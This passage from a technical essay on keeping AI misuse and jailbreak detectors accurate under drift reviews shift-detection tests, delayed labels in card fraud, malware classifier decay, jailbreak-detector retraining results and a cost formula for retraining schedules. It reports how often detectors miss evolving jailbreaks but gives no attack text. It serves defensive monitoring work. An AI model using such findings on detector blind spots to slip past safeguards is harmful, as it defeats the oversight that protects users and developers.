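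In the same example, the older and newer error rates would be three standard errors apart after about 330 new requests. ADWIN would need somewhat more, because it tries many splits, and the error rates on either side of a few of them will differ by chance. Bifet and Gavaldà proved limits on how often it raises false alarms or misses a change.

Neither method works well on a misuse detector's overall error rate. If 100 in a million requests are harmful, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% makes 10,009 errors. If it missed every harmful request, it would make 10,099. A developer should therefore track misses on labelled harmful requests separately from false alarms on harmless ones.

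### Comparing inputs when there are no labels

According to *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), labels for deployed safety classifiers typically don't arrive in real time, so periodic checks may reveal a problem only after days or weeks. The usual alternative is to test whether the inputs have changed. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many ways of doing this on pictures of digits and objects. The best one overall used the classifier itself:

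1. Run the classifier on a sample of old inputs and a sample of new ones, and keep the probability it gives to each class.
2. For each class, compare the two sets of probabilities. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, meaning the shares of inputs at or below each value.
3. Raise an alarm if any gap is too large to be chance, with a stricter cut-off when there are more classes.

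When a change affected every new picture, this method detected it 64% of the time from 100 pictures. When a change affected one picture in ten, the method detected it 25% of the time from 100 pictures and 66% from 10,000.

Misuse is far rarer than one request in ten. If 0.01% of requests are harmful and all of them change completely, the largest gap between the old and new distributions is at most 0.0001. Each sample would need about 370 million requests for a gap that small to be significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing all traffic is therefore nearly useless for noticing a new form of misuse, unless many people take it up at once.

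Narrower comparisons are more sensitive. *DriftGuard* (2026), which concerns toxic comments, adds monitors for particular kinds of harm because one kind can increase while the overall mix of text hardly changes. A developer could similarly compare only the requests with the highest misuse scores, but this wouldn't reveal misuse that the detector scores low.

Input comparisons also raise alarms over changes that don't reduce accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite range. Their method detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The method also raised an alarm when comparing the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. In chatbot traffic, exam season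 or a popular new film could set off similar alarms. The alarms in *Online Shift Detection* respond to a change in the share of harmful prompts as well as to new wording, so an alarm doesn't show that accuracy has fallen.

To tell whether a change in inputs had hurt a classifier's accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. They labelled only the inputs it most confidently classified as new, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of the total, and checked the original classifier's accuracy on those. For a misuse detector, the most unusual requests would mostly be harmless, so this check would find new false alarms more easily than new misses.

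Comparing inputs cannot reveal a change in which label is correct if the inputs themselves stay the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites several studies that reach this conclusion. A policy change like Anthropic's on vulnerability discovery is still easy to handle, because the company knows its own policy. Changes in the outside world are harder. For example, once a flaw in a common program becomes public, a request that was ordinary testing the week before may be a request for a working attack.

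The detector's own confidence isn't a reliable substitute for labels either. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that minimal updates to an underlying model can silently break toxicity detectors, and warns against relying on confidence alone.

### Late and selective labels in card fraud

Card companies do get labels, but slowly and unevenly. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues studied more than 75 million online payments in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards and label the payments on those cards within a day or so. Other payments stay unlabelled until a customer complains or enough time passes for the company to assume they were genuine.

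The quick labels are a biased sample because the current classifier selected them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one classifier on recent payments from the investigated cards and another on older payments whose labels had arrived late, then averaged the two probabilities. They retrained both classifiers every day. The average gave more precise alerts than a single classifier trained on all the data, in which late labels far outnumber quick ones.

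The classifier that used only investigated cards also had higher alert precision than the pooled one, although its AUROC over all payments was by far the worst. Recent, relevant labels evidently helped more than a representative sample for filling a short list of alerts.

The researchers tested the effect of a sudden change by joining pairs of non-consecutive months. Precision fell across the join by 12.5% for the classifier that used only late labels and by 7.7% for the average of the two classifiers.

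A misuse team can copy only half of this design, because its reviewers label flagged conversations but nobody complains about the missed ones. If the team assumes that every unflagged conversation is harmless, each miss becomes a mislabeled training example, and the next detector learns to make the same mistake. Reviewing some unflagged conversations, especially those just below the threshold, would correct some of these labels.

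### Malware classifiers tested in time order

Malware research has the clearest measurements of how fast security classifiers decay. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-tested two well-known classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With the usual random split, the classifiers had F1 scores of 91 and 83 out of 100. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the scores were 58 and 32. A random split lets a classifier train on later versions of the malware it must detect, which is impossible in real use.

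Pendlebury and colleagues then retrained the classifiers every month. In most versions, they added correct labels only for the apps the classifier was least certain about. The scores below are averages over the 24 monthly tests.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over two years | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| 1% | 709 | 70.8 | 45.6 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
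| 25% | 17,989 | 82.1 | 67.4 |
| All | 71,988 | 81.8 | 67.9 |

For the first classifier, the first 709 labels, about 30 a month, recovered more than half of what labelling everything could recover. That is about nine days' work for an average company, which can label 80 apps a day by an estimate that Pendlebury and colleagues cite. But even full monthly retraining left both classifiers well below their scores on the random split. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, adds that retrained classifiers may still perform inconsistently over time.

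Misuse detectors may not decay at the same rate as Android malware classifiers. The malware classifiers relied on technical features of apps, which change as Android does, whereas a request for help with a crime can stay much the same for years. Misuse is also much rarer than malware was in this dataset, so the few requests a detector is least certain about would include fewer examples of misuse to learn from.

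If the malicious and harmless apps in the training data for an Android malware classifier come from different periods, the classifier can do well by recognising the period, for instance from functions that Android introduced in between. A misuse dataset has the same problem if its harmful examples date from 2024 and its harmless ones come from this year's traffic, because the name of a recent AI model would then be a sign that an example is harmless.

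### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test for jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime*. Their data contain 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the detector at regular intervals, adding its own labels for each new batch of prompts to the training data as if they were correct. The retrained detector caught 99.7% of the last month's jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 94.5% for the detector that was never updated. Weekly and monthly retraining worked equally well.

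The interval mattered more when the detector started with only one week of human labels. These are the true-positive rates over the whole period at a false-positive rate of 0.3%:

| Retraining | With human labels | With the detector's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Monthly | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |

Label quality mattered more than how often the detector was retrained. Retraining it every two months on labels it had produced itself was no better than not retraining it.

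Retraining on a detector's own labels also shouldn't be limited to the examples it is uncertain about. When Piet and colleagues retrained weekly on the most uncertain half of the data, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% without retraining. Pendlebury and colleagues got good results from the most uncertain apps because they used the correct labels. A detector's own labels are most often wrong on those cases.

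Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. On two kinds of attack missing from the data, the continually retrained detector caught 10% and 14% of the prompts that succeeded. A slower check, which tests how a model responds to a suspicious prompt, caught 51% and 79%.

The decay in this study comes from new ways of framing requests, so it is little evidence about new hazards. Many of the daily samples were also simulated from the jailbreaks' popularity on a website. The benchmark treats the right label for a prompt as fixed, so it doesn't cover policy changes.

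### A simple retraining schedule

The best interval depends on how the cost of retraining compares with the cost of an outdated detector. Suppose retraining costs C, including labelling and tests, and the daily loss from drift starts at zero and grows by a every day. If the developer retrains every T days, the average loss is half of the final day's, or aT/2. Spreading the cost of retraining over the same T days gives

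average daily cost = C/T + aT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative, −C/T² + a/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2C/a)

With C = $20,000 and a = $100, this is √400 = 20 days. The average cost is then $2,000 a day, half of it from retraining and half from drift.

The jailbreak results offer a rough way to arrive at a figure like $100. The share of missed jailbreaks rose by 5.3 points in nine months, or about 0.02 points a day. For a service that receives 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day, that is 0.2 more misses each day than the day before. If the developer puts the cost of a miss at $500, a is about $100. Nobody knows the real cost of a miss, and in biology it could be enormous, so the formula is more useful for seeing which factors matter than for choosing a retraining date.

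The exact interval doesn't matter much. Retraining every 10 days or every 40 would cost $2,500 a day, only 25% more than the best schedule. The best interval varies with the inverse square root of the cost of a miss, so that cost has to quadruple before the interval halves.

Delays in releasing a new detector add to the cost without changing the best retraining interval. *When to Retrain* (2026) notes that the old model keeps running while the new one is in training. If D days pass between collecting the data and releasing the new detector, every detector starts out D days old, which adds aD to the average daily cost. A five-day delay adds $500 a day, however often the developer retrains. Cutting the delay by one day saves as much as cutting the interval by two days, before counting the cost of the extra retraining.

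### When the change is sudden

The formula assumes that losses grow steadily. If nothing changes for months, a developer on a 20-day schedule spends $1,000 a day on retraining for no benefit. If a new kind of misuse then appears overnight and adds $5,000 a day in losses, it continues for an average of 10 days until the next scheduled update, at a cost of $50,000. When a sudden change adds J a day and the next update is d days away, it roughly pays to retrain at once if

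J × d > C

Here, that is true whenever the next update is more than four days away. Retraining after particular events therefore makes sense, if the developer notices them and can collect examples of the new misuse quickly enough.

In malware detection, *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) reports that retraining only when drift was detected gave about the same accuracy as retraining at every interval. It detected drift by looking for changes in how well consecutive batches of programs form clusters.

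But an alarm that ignores costs can easily trigger the wrong number of updates. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven datasets, including electricity, flight delays and fake reviews. On the electricity data, a version of the drift detector ADWIN triggered one update on average, whether the cost of retraining was high or low. A planner who knew the future would have made no updates when the cost was high and an average of 5.6 when it was low.

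Their own method uses the accuracy of a handful of past models on later data to forecast the errors of the current model and of possible replacements. It then compares pessimistic estimates of the total cost with and without retraining. This method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. It works best when past changes in performance help predict later ones, so it would be of little use for a sudden new form of misuse.

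*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) considers retraining, warning a person, and going back to an earlier model as possible responses to a drift alarm. It found that faster labels improved results on some data streams but made them worse on another, so the value of faster labels depends on the kind of drift.

### Four reasons to update a misuse detector

For misuse detectors, the most important events are often ones the developer can anticipate. Three of the four events below need no statistical test.

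| Event | How the developer finds out | Likely update |
|---|---|---|
| A new hazard | From experts, incidents or unusual traffic | Collect harmful and harmless examples, then refit |
| A changed policy | It makes the change itself | Relabel old examples, then refit |
| A new underlying model | It makes the change itself | Refit probes and retest other detectors |
| Longer conversations | By measuring their length | Test on long inputs and redesign if necessary |

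A new hazard is the hardest kind of drift to notice because the detector may give it low scores. Before releasing a new capability, such as designing molecules, a developer can prepare for the misuse it might bring. To notice misuse that nobody predicted, the developer depends on outside reports and on people who read samples of traffic.

A policy change makes the label wrong on every old example it affects. If these examples stay in the training data with their old labels, they pull the detector back towards the old policy, so the developer has to correct or remove them as well as add new ones. The developer chooses when the policy takes effect, so it can have the new detector ready by then.

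Whether a detector needs retraining when the underlying model changes depends on the type of detector. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* recommends treating retraining as mandatory after every model update. This makes sense for activation probes, because the new model's internal states may differ, even though the ranking held after a model change in some of the experiments described earlier. Retraining a probe is also fairly easy. The correct labels for stored requests don't depend on the model, so the developer can run the same texts through the new model and fit the probe again. Stored answers are less useful, since the new model may write differently and be capable of more harm. A guard model that reads only requests doesn't need retraining until users change what they ask.

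A shift to longer conversations is easy to overlook because neither the hazard nor the policy has changed. Google DeepMind's early probes failed on very long inputs, so developers have good reason to track conversation length and retest a detector when conversations grow longer than those in its training data.

### Resetting the threshold or refitting the detector

Some drift can be corrected by changing only the threshold, as in the two-feature example from learning theory. The developer can check whether this is enough by scoring a small labelled sample of recent requests. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap heavily, the developer has to refit the detector.

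A developer who wants to flag 0.1% of requests can set the threshold at the score that 0.1% of recent traffic exceeds, without labelling anything. Checking the true-positive rate requires harmful examples, but not very many. If the detector catches 90% of harmful requests, an estimate from 100 representative examples will typically be off by about three percentage points.

Resetting the threshold automatically can hide a real increase in misuse. Suppose 100 of every million requests are misuse, and a detector flags 1,000 requests per million, including 90 of those 100. If misuse rises to 1,000 requests per million and the detector still catches 90% of it at the same threshold, the number of flags rises to about 1,810 per million, which should prompt someone to investigate. If software instead raises the threshold to keep the number at 1,000, the flag rate looks normal and the detector misses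 more of the new misuse.

Retraining a detector can do more than changing its threshold, but it doesn't always. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained their first malware classifier after raising the share of malware in the training data from 10% to 25%. They argue that this changes the shape of the boundary between the classes, while a new threshold only shifts it. Missed malware fell from 3,851 apps to 2,815, but false alarms rose from 965 to 2,156, and the average F1 score rose only from 58 to 62. Lowering the threshold would probably have produced much of the same change.

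A drifting detector can sometimes be repaired without retraining it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) leaves a safety classifier unchanged and adds a small layer that reads its internal states. The layer estimates how likely each decision is to conflict with the developer's policy and reverses the ones that look wrong. In the best case, this caught 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed. The same estimates are used to detect drift. When drift is detected, the system first updates the added layer using a limited number of labels, and it retrains the classifier only if that fails.

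Sandoval and Topcu tested a system that adds a trained layer on top of ready-made classifiers. They simulated ten waves of misuse, each from a harm category missing from that layer's training data, and the system detected all ten. In a broader test, it repaired most episodes of drift without retraining the classifier. This is encouraging for new hazards, but the ready-made classifiers may already have been trained on some of those categories. A concentrated wave is also much easier to notice than a few harmful requests spread over months of ordinary traffic.
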